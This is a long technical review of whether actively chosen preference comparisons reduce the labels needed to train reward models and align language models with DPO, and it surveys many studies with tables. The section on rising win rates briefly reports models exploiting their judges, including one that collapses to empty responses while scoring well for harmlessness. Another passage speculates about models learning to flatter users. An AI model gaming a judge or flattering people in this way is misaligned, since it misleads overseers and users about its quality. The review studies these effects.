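All of this advice depends on knowing whether a budget is small or large, which can't be judged from the number of labels alone. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are the same size, but Machnio and colleagues place the start of the last phase at 8,300 labels on one and 37,900 on the other. They found these points by analysing completed runs, and one of their measurements uses the true class of every example in the pool. A rule that switched strategy at these points improved on the fixed strategies, but a real project couldn't have used it, because finding the points requires labels the project wouldn't yet have. Hacohen and colleagues left determining where the small-budget phase ends to future work.

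*How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (Guy Hacohen and Daphna Weinshall, 2023) introduces SelectAL, a method for choosing a strategy to suit the label budget. SelectAL removes a few of a project's existing labels at a time, choosing them as a small-budget strategy, a large-budget strategy or random sampling would. If the model suffers most from losing typical examples, which the small-budget strategy picks, the project is still in the small-budget phase. The test needs an existing labelled set, repeated retraining and some held-out labels to measure the damage. Bae and colleagues tried to reproduce it without the original code, which was not public, and got "extremely inconsistent and unreliable estimates of the regime".

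Uncertainty Herding adjusts gradually, so it needs no fixed switching point, but it too must hold back some labels to check the network's confidence, and a check based on five or ten labels is very rough. Mussmann and Liang's advice to wait until the test error falls below about 10% before selecting actively is simpler, but for human preferences the error would probably never fall that low, and sampling would stay random.

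A project could instead try two strategies side by side and keep the better one. If one resulting reward model is two percentage points more accurate than the other, and the two disagree on 10% of comparisons, it would take about 1,000 test labels to tell them apart with reasonable confidence. A cold start of a few hundred labels would already be over by then.

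## Does active selection reduce the comparisons needed to train a reward model?

Three studies that trained reward models on labels from real people found that active selection gave no clear saving over random sampling. A fourth found a saving factor of 1.5 on one dataset and 3.1 on another. Experiments with simulated annotators, including the earliest ones on robots and video games, have been more favourable to active selection.

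### Simulated robots and Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used RLHF to train simulated robots and Atari players. People compared pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in which better things happened. To choose which pairs to show, the researchers trained three reward models on different random resamples of the labels. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions varied most.

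Christiano and colleagues then replaced this rule with random choice to see what it contributed. A program supplied the labels from each task's true score, 700 per robot task and about 5,500 per game. The rule improved results in some tasks and worsened them in others, and they called it "a crude approximation". Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, interpreted the same results as an improvement in about three-quarters of the tasks. Each curve averaged only three to five runs, so some of the gains and losses were probably due to chance.

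The timing of the labels also mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected every label at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the task. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. A fair comparison should therefore spread the randomly sampled labels over the whole of training too. Otherwise, a study could credit the selection rule with a gain that came from collecting labels later.

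*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that uses simulated annotators with human-like flaws. One gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, one drew its answers from the Bradley–Terry formula, and others declared ties, skipped pairs or gave most weight to the end of a clip. On a four-legged walking robot, with ten runs per method, rules that chose pairs by uncertainty beat random sampling, but rules that spread the labels over different kinds of clip did not and took longer to run.

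The uncertainty rules also selected more tied pairs than random sampling did, yet they produced better walkers. A declared tie is useful because it trains the reward model to score two clips equally. A person who has to pick a winner between two equally good responses chooses at random, and it takes many such choices to establish that the responses are equally good.

Improving other parts of the process sometimes helps more than improving selection. *LEMUR* (2026) reports a modest gain from picking the most uncertain pairs out of ten times as many candidates, and a much larger effect from how much behaviour each clip showed.

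Results with real people are weaker. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) had six people each judge 100 pairs of paths through a maze. With 15 labels from the combined pool, random choice scored 122.5 and ensemble disagreement scored 122.6, while three other active rules scored between 104 and 107. Training on the true reward scored 134.6. The paper attributes the tie between disagreement and random choice to the small pool, because disagreement did consistently better with many more pairs to choose from.

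*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested newer ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, again on control tasks. With crowdsourced labels, active selection did no better than random sampling for any of the methods.

### No gain on Reddit summaries

Gleave and Irving extended the test to language models. They used a dataset that Nisan Stiennon and colleagues collected in 2020, in which people compared two machine-written summaries of the same Reddit post. The pool contained 92,858 comparisons.

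Their reward models started from a language model with 417 million parameters. To build an ensemble, they copied it several times, gave each copy a new last layer with random weights, and trained each whole copy on a random half of the labels. For each of 4,096 labels, they drew 16 comparisons at random and kept the one with the best score under one of three rules: uncertainty sampling, Christiano and colleagues' variance rule, or Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling chose one member of the ensemble at random, then picked the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward.

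Over five seeds, no rule was significantly more accurate than random sampling, either on new Reddit comparisons or on summaries of news articles.

The experiment could have missed a saving of almost half the labels, though. Even after training on the whole pool, the same model agreed with people only 61.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of ±3 points. If the accuracy of the models in the active learning test varied as much, the test could not have detected a one-point gain. In the fit reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gaining one point of accuracy takes nearly twice as many labels, if not more.

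Gleave and Irving also checked the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained one model on all the human labels and used it as a simulated annotator, so they knew the exact probability behind every label. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from this annotator and compared the members' disagreement about each pair with the ensemble's actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement accounts for just 13% of the variation in error, so selecting comparisons by disagreement will often pick ones the model already predicts well.

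### Separating model uncertainty from label noise

An ensemble can in principle separate model uncertainty from label noise with a subtraction:

model uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

The entropy of the average prediction is the total uncertainty, and the average entropy of the members' predictions estimates the label noise. BALD's score is the first minus the second, which equals the committee score based on KL divergence. The three comparisons below use hypothetical predictions from a two-member ensemble, with entropy in bits.

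| Probability each member gives to response A | Total uncertainty | Label noise | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 45% and 55% | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 10% and 90% | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |

Plain uncertainty sampling gives all three the same score, although the model would probably learn most from a label on the last one. Gleave and Irving suspect that this is why uncertainty sampling failed. Label noise in preference data is large and varies a lot between comparisons, so it can easily outweigh the differences in model uncertainty.

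Label noise doesn't explain why the variance rule also failed, because that rule ignores noise that all the ensemble members agree about. Gleave and Irving's explanation is that the members were too similar. They all started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the new last layer and the choice of labels. If that model is poor at detecting when a summary gets a medical detail wrong, every member may predict 50% for such a pair. The calculation then attributes all the uncertainty to label noise, even though more labels might have taught the model to detect the error.

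Neither problem arose when Christiano and colleagues tested their selection rule. Their reward models for the robot tasks were small networks trained from scratch, and the program that supplied the labels made no mistakes.

If the explanation is right, pretraining makes active selection less effective. Pretraining saves labels by starting the reward model close to a good solution, but the closer the ensemble members stay to that starting point, the less informative their disagreement is. Gleave and Irving suggest training several separate base models, which would be expensive, or using far larger ensembles. They tested only one task, and note that random sampling may be unusually strong on it.

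### A saving factor of 1.5 on the same data

Another problem with selecting from the Reddit pool is that its comparisons cover only about 14,000 different posts, because people judged several pairs of summaries for each one. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) selected 320 comparisons at a time by model uncertainty alone, and some posts appeared more than ten times in a single batch.

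Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term that favours posts unlike the ones already labelled. With the settings they chose, it amounts to

score = model uncertainty + 0.01 × [log D − ψ(n + 1)]

D is the distance from a post to its 13th-nearest neighbour in the pool, so it is larger for unusual posts. n is the number of labelled examples within that distance, and ψ is a standard function that grows roughly like a logarithm. The first labelled neighbour lowers the bracket by 1, the second by 1/2 and the third by 1/3. Even with a weight of 0.01, this term matters when the ensemble mostly agrees, because model uncertainty is then also tiny, as in the middle row of the table above. BAL-PM updates n after every pick, so it can avoid duplicates within a batch without retraining.

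BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random sampling on Reddit summaries, a saving factor of 1.5, and 68% fewer on news summaries, a factor of 3.1. In both tests, the reward models were trained only on Reddit comparisons. One of the main advantages of random sampling is that the sample resembles the test data, and it loses that advantage when the test uses news articles. The Reddit figure is therefore the better guide for a project whose pool resembles the prompts its model will receive.

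Gleave and Irving's experiment differed from this one in several ways.

| | Gleave and Irving | Melo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 4,096 | About 24,000 |
| Reward model | Whole network of 417 million parameters | Small networks on frozen features from a model of 7 billion |
| Selection | Best of 16 random comparisons | Best 320 in the whole pool |
| Rule | Uncertainty, variance or Thompson sampling | Model uncertainty plus diversity of prompts |
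| Measure | Accuracy | Log-likelihood |
| Saving factor on Reddit | No significant gain | 1.5 |

The selection rule seems to be the most important difference. Melo and colleagues also tested BALD, which uses model uncertainty alone, with the same budget, features and measure as BAL-PM, and it did no better than random sampling on Reddit. This was still true with larger base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, while BAL-PM's saving stayed at 31% to 32%. Removing either term from BAL-PM made it worse. Replacing model uncertainty with total uncertainty also made it worse, as one would expect if label noise is the problem.

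Duplicates are a less convincing explanation for Gleave and Irving's own result. If comparisons are spread evenly over the posts, fewer than 1% of random sets of 16 comparisons include the same post twice. Their selection rules could pick a post again later in the run, but could hardly fill a batch with comparisons from that post.

Some of BAL-PM's gain may come from not repeating posts, which doesn't require a reward model. Drawing one random comparison per post would cover every post after 14,000 labels, whereas ordinary random sampling would cover about two-thirds of them. Melo and colleagues didn't include this baseline. The closest method they tested was BAL-PM without the uncertainty term, which did worse than the full method.

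How much the 1.5 figure matters depends on the measure. Log-likelihood depends on the probability that the reward model gives to each human choice, so raising a correct prediction from 55% to 65% improves it without changing accuracy. Gains in log-likelihood therefore may not change which response the model ranks higher.

The improvement was also small in absolute terms. Melo and colleagues' Reddit scores ran from roughly 0.63 with 2,000 labels to 0.61 with 24,000, where lower is better and guessing gets 0.69. If the score falls steadily with the logarithm of the number of labels, a saving factor of 1.5 corresponds to a difference of about 0.003, like giving the human's choice a probability of 54.3% instead of 54.2%. Melo and colleagues left the effect on a finished chatbot to future work.

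Melo and colleagues used another 33,083 human labels, which the saving factor doesn't count, to decide when to stop training and to tune BAL-PM's settings. At the end of the run, a saving factor of 1.5 means that 16,000 chosen labels are as useful as 24,000 random ones, a saving of 8,000. A real project could use a much smaller validation set or reuse the published settings, but it would still need some labels beyond those counted.

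### How much one comparison can teach

The rules above look for comparisons about which the model is unsure. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, calculate instead how precisely a label would determine the reward model's weights. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of the features that reach the network's last layer. If d is the difference between two responses' features, the Fisher information of the comparison is

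information = p(1 − p) × d dᵀ

Here p is the probability that people prefer the first response, and d dᵀ is the outer product of d with itself, a grid whose entry in row i and column j is dᵢ × dⱼ. If two responses differ by 3 on one feature and are equal on the other, the grid contains a single 9 and zeros elsewhere. The label then helps determine only the weight on the feature that differs.

Mussmann and Liang's theory of uncertainty sampling also used the factor p(1 − p). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this factor is 0.25 when the two rewards are equal, 0.105 when they differ by 2 and 0.018 when they differ by 4. Shen and colleagues liken a pair with a large reward gap to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, from which one learns little about how good either player is.

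The factor p(1 − p) is largest for ties, but labelling two identical responses, which always tie, gives the model no information because d is zero. Making the responses more different increases d dᵀ, but it often also widens the reward gap, which reduces p(1 − p).

The balance is easy to calculate when the responses differ only in the direction that determines the reward. If the weight vector has length 1, the length of d equals the reward gap, and the information about that direction is the gap squared times p(1 − p).

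| Reward gap | People who prefer the better response | p(1 − p) | Gap² × p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.0025 | 0.09 |

The maximum is at a gap in predicted reward of about 2.4. Differences in features that don't affect the predicted reward leave the gap unchanged, so they add information without reducing p(1 − p). The most informative comparisons are therefore between responses that have a moderate reward gap and differ in many other ways.

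Shen and colleagues look for the batch of comparisons whose total information matrix has the largest determinant, a rule that statisticians call D-optimal design. With two features that don't interact, the determinant is the information about one weight times the information about the other. A batch that provides 10 units about one weight and 0.1 about the other scores 1, while a batch that provides 5 about each scores 25. A batch of near-duplicates scores badly because its comparisons all add information about the same weights, so the rule doesn't need a separate diversity term.

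D-optimal design is meant to determine every weight in the reward model, including those that could never change which response ranks higher. Zhao and Jun list it among the standard criteria that earlier work had applied to preference labels. Their own rule is designed only to learn which response is better.

Shen and colleagues tested two versions of their rule, one of which also counted the information from earlier labels. They used prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, with responses and features from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They ran each of eight methods with five seeds and measured how well each reward model ranked 500 responses to a prompt and how good its top choice was. Both versions did better than random sampling and the other rules, with less variation between runs, and smaller batches improved them further. Shen and colleagues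 show these gains only as curves and don't calculate how many labels the rule saved.

An existing reward model supplied all the labels. It scores every response on one consistent scale, so the Bradley–Terry formula describes its labels better than it would describe a crowd's. It can also compare responses to different prompts, and allowing such comparisons made every method more efficient. People might find these comparisons much harder, for example when judging a good poem against a good answer about tax.

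### Finding the best response

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used selection for a narrower purpose, to train a reward model to find the best of 100 responses to a prompt. The model didn't need to rank the poor responses correctly. For each training prompt, a small language model wrote 100 responses, and the selection rule chose two for a simulated annotator to compare. The baseline, passive exploration, chose two at random. A random pair includes the best of the 100 responses only 2% of the time, so most of the baseline's labels compare responses that the finished system would never choose.

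Their preferred rule, double Thompson sampling, uses a network that can produce many plausible versions of the reward model. The rule draws one version and selects the response that version scores highest, then draws others until one scores a different response highest. Both responses in the pair therefore have some chance of being the best.

Double Thompson sampling needed far fewer comparisons than passive exploration to reach high win rates. It also did better than infomax, which picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain across versions of the reward model and so may use labels on responses that earlier comparisons have shown to be poor. A simpler rule that favours high-scoring responses without estimating uncertainty also needed many more comparisons than double Thompson sampling, so the gain didn't come only from avoiding bad responses.

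Other methods, such as *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), choose pairs of responses with a large predicted difference in quality because such pairs work well for fine-tuning a language model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* claims much larger benefits from choosing responses actively.

The advantage of double Thompson sampling depends on having many responses to choose from. Melo and colleagues, like Gleave and Irving, selected from pairs that people had already judged, so they could use real human labels but couldn't look for better responses. Dwaracherla and colleagues could create new pairs throughout training, but they needed a simulated annotator to judge them. That annotator also determined the win rates, so the experiment measures how quickly the method learns the annotator's preferences, which may be easier to learn than those of a group of people.

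## Does active selection reduce the labels needed to align a language model?

The number of labels needed to train the finished language model matters most to a project, because users see that model's responses, not the reward model's scores. Most recent experiments measure this with DPO, which skips the reward model. Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, random pairs of responses usually trained a model about as well as actively chosen pairs, and sometimes clearly better. In the other, 5,000 to 10,000 chosen pairs trained a better model than 60,000 random ones, a saving factor of at least 6. Much of the difference comes from the responses available to the selection rules.

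### Random pairs in online DPO

In online DPO, the model keeps writing new responses as it trains, and an annotator compares pairs of them. All the responses are therefore on-policy. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared random pairs with a selection rule based on one that William Muldrew and colleagues proposed in 2024. The rule first keeps the prompts on which the model's responses have the highest entropy, which it estimates from M sampled responses:

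entropy(x) ≈ −(1/M) Σ log π(response | x)

A request for a poem scores highly because the model could answer it in many ways, while a simple sum scores close to zero. Among the prompts it keeps, the rule then picks the pairs with the largest margin:

margin = |r(A) − r(B)|, where r = β log(π/π₀)

Here r is the implicit reward that DPO derives from the language model itself, so the rule doesn't need a separate reward model.

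Oh and colleagues trained three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters and one of 7 billion, with 10,000 labels and three seeds for each setting. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets and from UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions. The simulated annotators ranged from a small, weak reward model called DeBERTa to OpenAI's GPT-5, and each annotator also judged the models trained on its labels. Each win rate compares the trained model with the same model before DPO, so 50% means no improvement. The table shows every comparison with a GPT-5 model as the annotator.

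| Prompts | Model | Annotator | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |

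Random pairs did better than selected pairs in all six comparisons. With GPT-5 itself, 10,000 selected labels did not improve the model. The standard deviation across seeds was under one point for both methods, so the 5.7-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A test at a single label budget can't determine the exact saving factor, but here it would be below 1.

With weaker annotators, the results were mixed. Overall, random pairs had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of prompts, model and annotator. Oh and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model needs only a little steering, which almost any pair of its own responses provides.

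The experiments used only one selection rule, which doesn't account for variety among the pairs it picks, and no model larger than 7 billion parameters. Selection also made each round of labelling and training take about 20 times as long.

### When the win rate rises and the model gets worse

A model can raise its win rate by exploiting the judge's weaknesses, so Oh and colleagues also measured accuracy on seven standard tests of general ability. After training on randomly selected harmlessness pairs with DeBERTa as the annotator, Qwen3-1.7B won 97.9% of its comparisons, but its accuracy on these tests fell by 5.3 points.

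When the annotator was Beaver, a reward model trained for safety, Gemma-2B's average response shrank from 206 characters to 4 after 300 training steps, and by step 500 the model produced only empty responses. Its win rate still passed 70%, presumably because an empty response can't contain anything harmful. A selection rule that reached that win rate with half as many labels would therefore only have made the model useless sooner.

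Selection sometimes prevented these collapses. On harmlessness prompts, random pairs lowered Gemma-2B's accuracy by an average of 9.6 points with Beaver and 12.4 points with DeBERTa, while selected pairs left it within 0.4 points of where it began. But each average covers only three runs. With Beaver, the standard deviation was 15.9 points, about what one run that collapsed and two that did not would produce.

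On UltraFeedback prompts with DeBERTa, selected pairs lowered Llama-3.2-3B's average accuracy by 9.4 points, while random pairs raised it by 1.1 points. Across all 27 combinations, however, average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six with random pairs and in three with selected pairs, which is weak evidence that selection makes training safer. None of these drops occurred with a GPT-5 model as the annotator, so a better annotator may prevent them more reliably than selection does.

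### Why large margins stop being useful

Muldrew and colleagues' rule picks pairs on which the model already has a strong opinion. This can help if the opinion is wrong. Averaged over many annotators, a label on a pair pushes the model in proportion to

q − p

where q is the share of people who prefer response A and p is the probability that the model gives to that choice. Suppose the margin is 4 in favour of A, so that p is 98%. If only 60% of people prefer A, the push is 0.38 towards B, a large correction. If 98% of people prefer A, the push is zero and the label teaches the model nothing. The rule therefore runs out of useful pairs as the model's opinions become more accurate.

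The rule also has a cold-start problem. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, π and π₀ were the same model when DPO began, so every implicit reward was zero, all the margins were equal, and the rule had no basis for choosing one pair over another.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026) also tested Muldrew and colleagues' rule in *ActiveDPO* and gave a similar explanation for why its advantage fades. The rule did well with Gemma-2B, but with Llama-2-7B it ended up worse than random sampling after doing well in the first round.

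Their own rule asks how a label would change the model's weights. For each pair, it calculates g, the difference between the gradients of the two implicit rewards. A gradient lists how much the reward would change if each weight changed slightly. The score is

score = √(gᵀ V⁻¹ g)

where V adds up g gᵀ over the pairs labelled so far. The rule is closely related to D-optimal design, which Shen and colleagues used for reward models, but it works with the gradients of the model being trained. Suppose earlier pairs have contributed 9 units to V in one direction and 1 unit in another. A new pair whose g has length 1 scores 1/3 if it points in the first direction and 1 if it points in the second, so the rule favours changes that earlier labels haven't covered.

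A full gradient has billions of entries, so Lin and colleagues calculate the gradient only for a small set of added weights and compress the result to 8,192 numbers. They also scale every gradient to the same magnitude, because magnitude otherwise varies with the length of the response.

Lin and colleagues compared ActiveDPO with random sampling on two datasets (Reddit summaries and long answers to questions), using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, the current model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 random prompts, which gave 3,000 pairs, and each selection rule chose 50 of them for a simulated annotator to label. ActiveDPO earned higher average rewards than random sampling across these settings, with the same training for both. Lin and colleagues show the results only as curves. For Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries, the methods' rewards had nearly converged by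 the last round.

So selection can help with on-policy responses, at least when there are very few labels. At 50 labels per round, it would take 200 rounds to reach the 10,000 labels in Oh and colleagues' experiments. Lin and colleagues also expect selection methods to perform alike on very noisy data, and say that differences tend to shrink as models get larger. Very noisy data and large models are both common in alignment work.

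Another of their experiments suggests that preference data selected for one model may not suit another. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different halves of a dataset, then trained each copy separately on three sets of preference labels. One of the sets produced the best win rate for one copy and the worst for the other.

### Choosing from thirty models' responses

Melikidze and colleagues selected from much more varied responses. For each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, they collected responses from 30 language models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Every prompt received one comparison, so the selection rules determined only which two of its 30 responses were compared.

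Melikidze and colleagues used an ensemble of 20 small networks, built on the features of an existing reward model, to predict each response's reward r and the uncertainty σ of that prediction. They updated the ensemble with new labels from a simulated annotator after every 64 prompts. They then used the chosen pairs to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model.

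Three of the rules come from research on dueling bandits, in which a learner looks for the best option by comparing two at a time. Dwaracherla and colleagues had already tested two of them, infomax (which selects comparisons with uncertain outcomes) and double Thompson sampling (which favors the best responses). The third, MaxMinLCB, selects the response with the best worst-case chance of winning a comparison and pairs it with the response it might do worst against.

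Melikidze and colleagues added two rules that look for one good response and one bad one. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a plausible reward for every response and takes the highest, then draws again and takes the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair that could have the largest gap in reward:

score(A, B) = [r(A) + cσ(A)] − [r(B) − cσ(B)]

The constant c sets how much weight the rule gives to uncertainty. If c = 1, A's predicted reward is 2, B's is 0, and each has an uncertainty of 1, the score is 4.

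The table shows the improvement over the starting model. The DPO column averages four tests, which cover maths, instruction following, truthfulness and chat quality. The reward column uses RewardBench 2. The last column is the average gap between the preferred and rejected responses on the annotator's five-point scale.

| How each pair was chosen | DPO gain | Reward-model gain | Quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
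| Random | +0.046 | +0.278 | 1.0 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 | 0.5 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 | 0.3 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.230 | 0.2 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.312 | 2.8 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.339 | 2.6 |
| Best and worst of all 30, after scoring every response | +0.111 | +0.318 | 3.3 |
| Large Qwen model against small Qwen model, no labels | +0.137 | +0.100 | 1.6 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in DPO gain and 0.02 in reward-model gain as significant. By that standard, all three bandit rules produced worse language models than random sampling, and both new rules produced much better ones. The chat-quality test accounts for more than half of DRTS's lead over random sampling, but without it the average gains are still 0.083 for DRTS and 0.036 for random sampling. DRTS also led by 0.047 to 0.068 on three other prompt collections.

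The reward-model results are less certain. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the new rules with five seeds, the average reward-model gains were +0.277 for DRTS and +0.282 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the +0.278 from a single run of random sampling. The settings may have differed, because they tuned the rules separately for DPO and for reward modelling. The DPO gains in these repeats were +0.114 and +0.101, still more than twice random sampling's.

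### Why DPO needed so few pairs

Double Thompson sampling suited Dwaracherla and colleagues' goal of finding the best response, but it did badly here because it paired excellent responses with each other. Its preferred responses averaged 4.86 and its rejected responses 4.58, compared with 4.75 and 1.97 for DRTS. The language model therefore benefited more from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses than from the quality of the preferred ones.

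DPO makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. If the two are almost equally good, the label may depend on a minor detail or an annotator's mistake, and the next label may push the model the other way. Labels are more consistent when one response is clearly better. If 60 of 100 labels favour a behaviour and 40 oppose it, the net push is 20, while with a split of 95 to 5 it is 90. This is probably why 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by the new rules trained a better language model than 60,000 random pairs.

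Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset of random ones, a saving factor of only 1.5. A reward model also has to rank responses that are close in quality, which it can't learn just from comparisons between very good and very bad ones. Melikidze and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than quality gaps for reward modelling, which would explain why random sampling does well.

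The benefit also depends on the training algorithm. Melikidze and colleagues repeated the experiment with SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use the starting model as a reference. Random pairs then gave a gain of +0.166, more than any selection method achieved with DPO, and DRTS gave +0.181. The lead of 0.015 is no larger than the standard deviation between SimPO runs. As with image networks, better training brought random sampling close to the best selection rule. But DRTS got near its best result with far fewer pairs, so it would help a project with a small label budget even with SimPO.

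### A rule that needs no labels

The largest DPO gain in the table came from a rule that used no annotator. It paired a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model and marked the larger model's response as better.

The idea comes from the delta learning hypothesis. Scott Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the difference in quality between two responses matters more for preference training than how good either one is. The developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 have used the method.

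If the best DPO result needed no labels, the tests were probably measuring something that doesn't require human judgement, such as whether a model writes more like a strong model than a weak one. A sixfold saving on those tests doesn't show that a project could learn people's particular wishes from a sixth as many labels. If both Qwen models flatter their users, ranking their responses by model size wouldn't teach a third model to stop, and might teach it to flatter more skilfully. A person could correct this by choosing a frank response over a flattering one.

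The same rule produced by far the worst reward model (+0.100). Every comparison involved the same two authors, so a reward model could fit the data by learning to recognise each author's style, which wouldn't help it judge other authors' responses. Melikidze and colleagues also attribute the failure to a lack of variety. With SimPO, the rule produced a worse language model than random pairs did.

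### Why the two studies disagree

In Oh and colleagues' experiments, every response to a prompt came from the same model at the same moment. Most of the responses were probably similar in quality, which would leave a selection rule few pairs with a wide gap to choose from. Melikidze and colleagues' pool, by contrast, mixed some of the best open models with some that were more than a thousand times smaller.

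They tested how much the mixture mattered by running DRTS on smaller pools.

| Models that wrote the responses | DPO gain with DRTS |
|---|---|
| All 30 | +0.112 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 |
| 15 smallest | +0.073 |
| 15 largest | +0.017 |

When the pool included only the 15 largest models, most of the gain disappeared, and the result was worse than random sampling from the full pool (+0.046). Removing the bad responses also removed most of what the rule was selecting for.

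The rules also predicted quality differently. Oh and colleagues' rule relied on implicit rewards that started at zero, while Melikidze and colleagues' rules started with features from a strong reward model that other researchers had already trained on preference labels. The saving factor of 6 excludes those earlier labels, and a project with an unusual task might not find a suitable reward model.

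A developer whose model is already among the best can't easily get much better responses from other models, so its situation is closer to the one in Oh and colleagues' experiments. A team training a small model could copy Melikidze and colleagues' mixed pool, but it would be worth first trying a random baseline that pairs a random response from one of the larger models with a random response from one of the smaller ones. This would give wide gaps in quality without a reward model, and more variety than always using the same two Qwen models. Melikidze and colleagues didn't test this baseline, so it isn't clear how much their rules would improve on it.

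### Prompts that produce varied responses

Developers can also choose which prompts to label. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) look for prompts to which a model gives both good and bad responses. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to hack a computer one time and comply the next. Comparing those responses teaches it more than comparing two answers to whether it is an AI assistant, because it says yes each time in slightly different words.

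To measure this, Guo and colleagues sample five responses to a prompt and use an existing reward model to predict p, the probability that people would prefer one response to another:

preference variance = average of (p − 0.5)² over all pairs

If all five responses are equally good, the variance is 0. If one is far better than four equal others, 4 of the 10 pairs contribute 0.25 each, so the average is 0.1. The maximum is 0.25.

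They prove that a prompt's effect on the model during DPO, measured by the size of the gradient, is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance, so dividing the variance by eight halves the limit. A prompt with very low variance therefore can't have much effect on the model, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a high-variance prompt will have more.

Guo and colleagues then trained models on the highest-variance half of the prompts, on a random half, and on the lowest-variance half. The reward model supplied the labels. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, the chat-quality test that Melikidze and colleagues also used.

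| Model | Prompts | Highest variance | Random | Lowest variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | UltraFeedback | 36.2% | 34.9% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chatbot Arena | 36.2% | 33.6% | 32.9% |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 31.2% | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Chatbot Arena | 32.5% | 29.1% | 28.2% |

The high-variance prompts beat random ones by 0.2 to 3.4 points, and by 1.2 to 2.4 points on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard. But the low-variance prompts also beat random ones in two of the four Arena-Hard comparisons, once by 1.1 points, which suggests chance can shift these scores by about a point. The evidence supports a small gain from skipping prompts that always get the same answer.

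Guo and colleagues also report that the tenth of UltraFeedback with the highest variance trained a better model than the whole dataset, with win rates of 34.3% and 32.5%. This looks like a saving factor of 10, but the comparison is with the full dataset, not with a random tenth. The model trained on everything reached its peak after about 64% of its training and didn't improve after that, so a much smaller random sample might have done almost as well. (Guo and colleagues describe the labels as human, but a language model supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback.)

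### Sending only disputed prompts to the annotator

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, use an ensemble of reward models to decide which prompts need an annotator at all. For each prompt, the current language model writes 20 responses, and each of 20 reward models votes for its favourite. The disagreement score is the entropy of the votes:

score(x) = −Σ v log v

where v is the share of votes that each response receives. If all 20 agree, the score is 0, and if they split evenly between two responses, it is 0.69. In each batch, AERO sends the prompts with higher scores to the annotator. The ensemble labels the rest itself, using the pair about which it is most confident. The language model trains on both kinds of label, but the reward models train only on the annotator's, so they can't reinforce their own mistakes.

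The comparison methods were ordinary online DPO, which labels a random pair for every prompt, and SEA, an earlier method that also mixes real and synthetic labels. The table gives the final length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with the number of annotator labels in brackets.

| Model | Online DPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.9% (64,000) | 14.2% (45,300) | 15.3% (31,500) |
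| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.8% (64,000) | 11.5% (45,300) | 11.7% (27,300) |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.5% (38,400) | 44.4% (27,300) | 44.4% (18,300) |

AERO did better than online DPO with about half as many labels. On Arena-Hard, however, its 8-billion-parameter model scored 17.2% after adjusting for style, compared with 17.7% for online DPO and 17.0% for the model before any preference training. These differences are within the margin of error, so neither method clearly improved the model on this benchmark.

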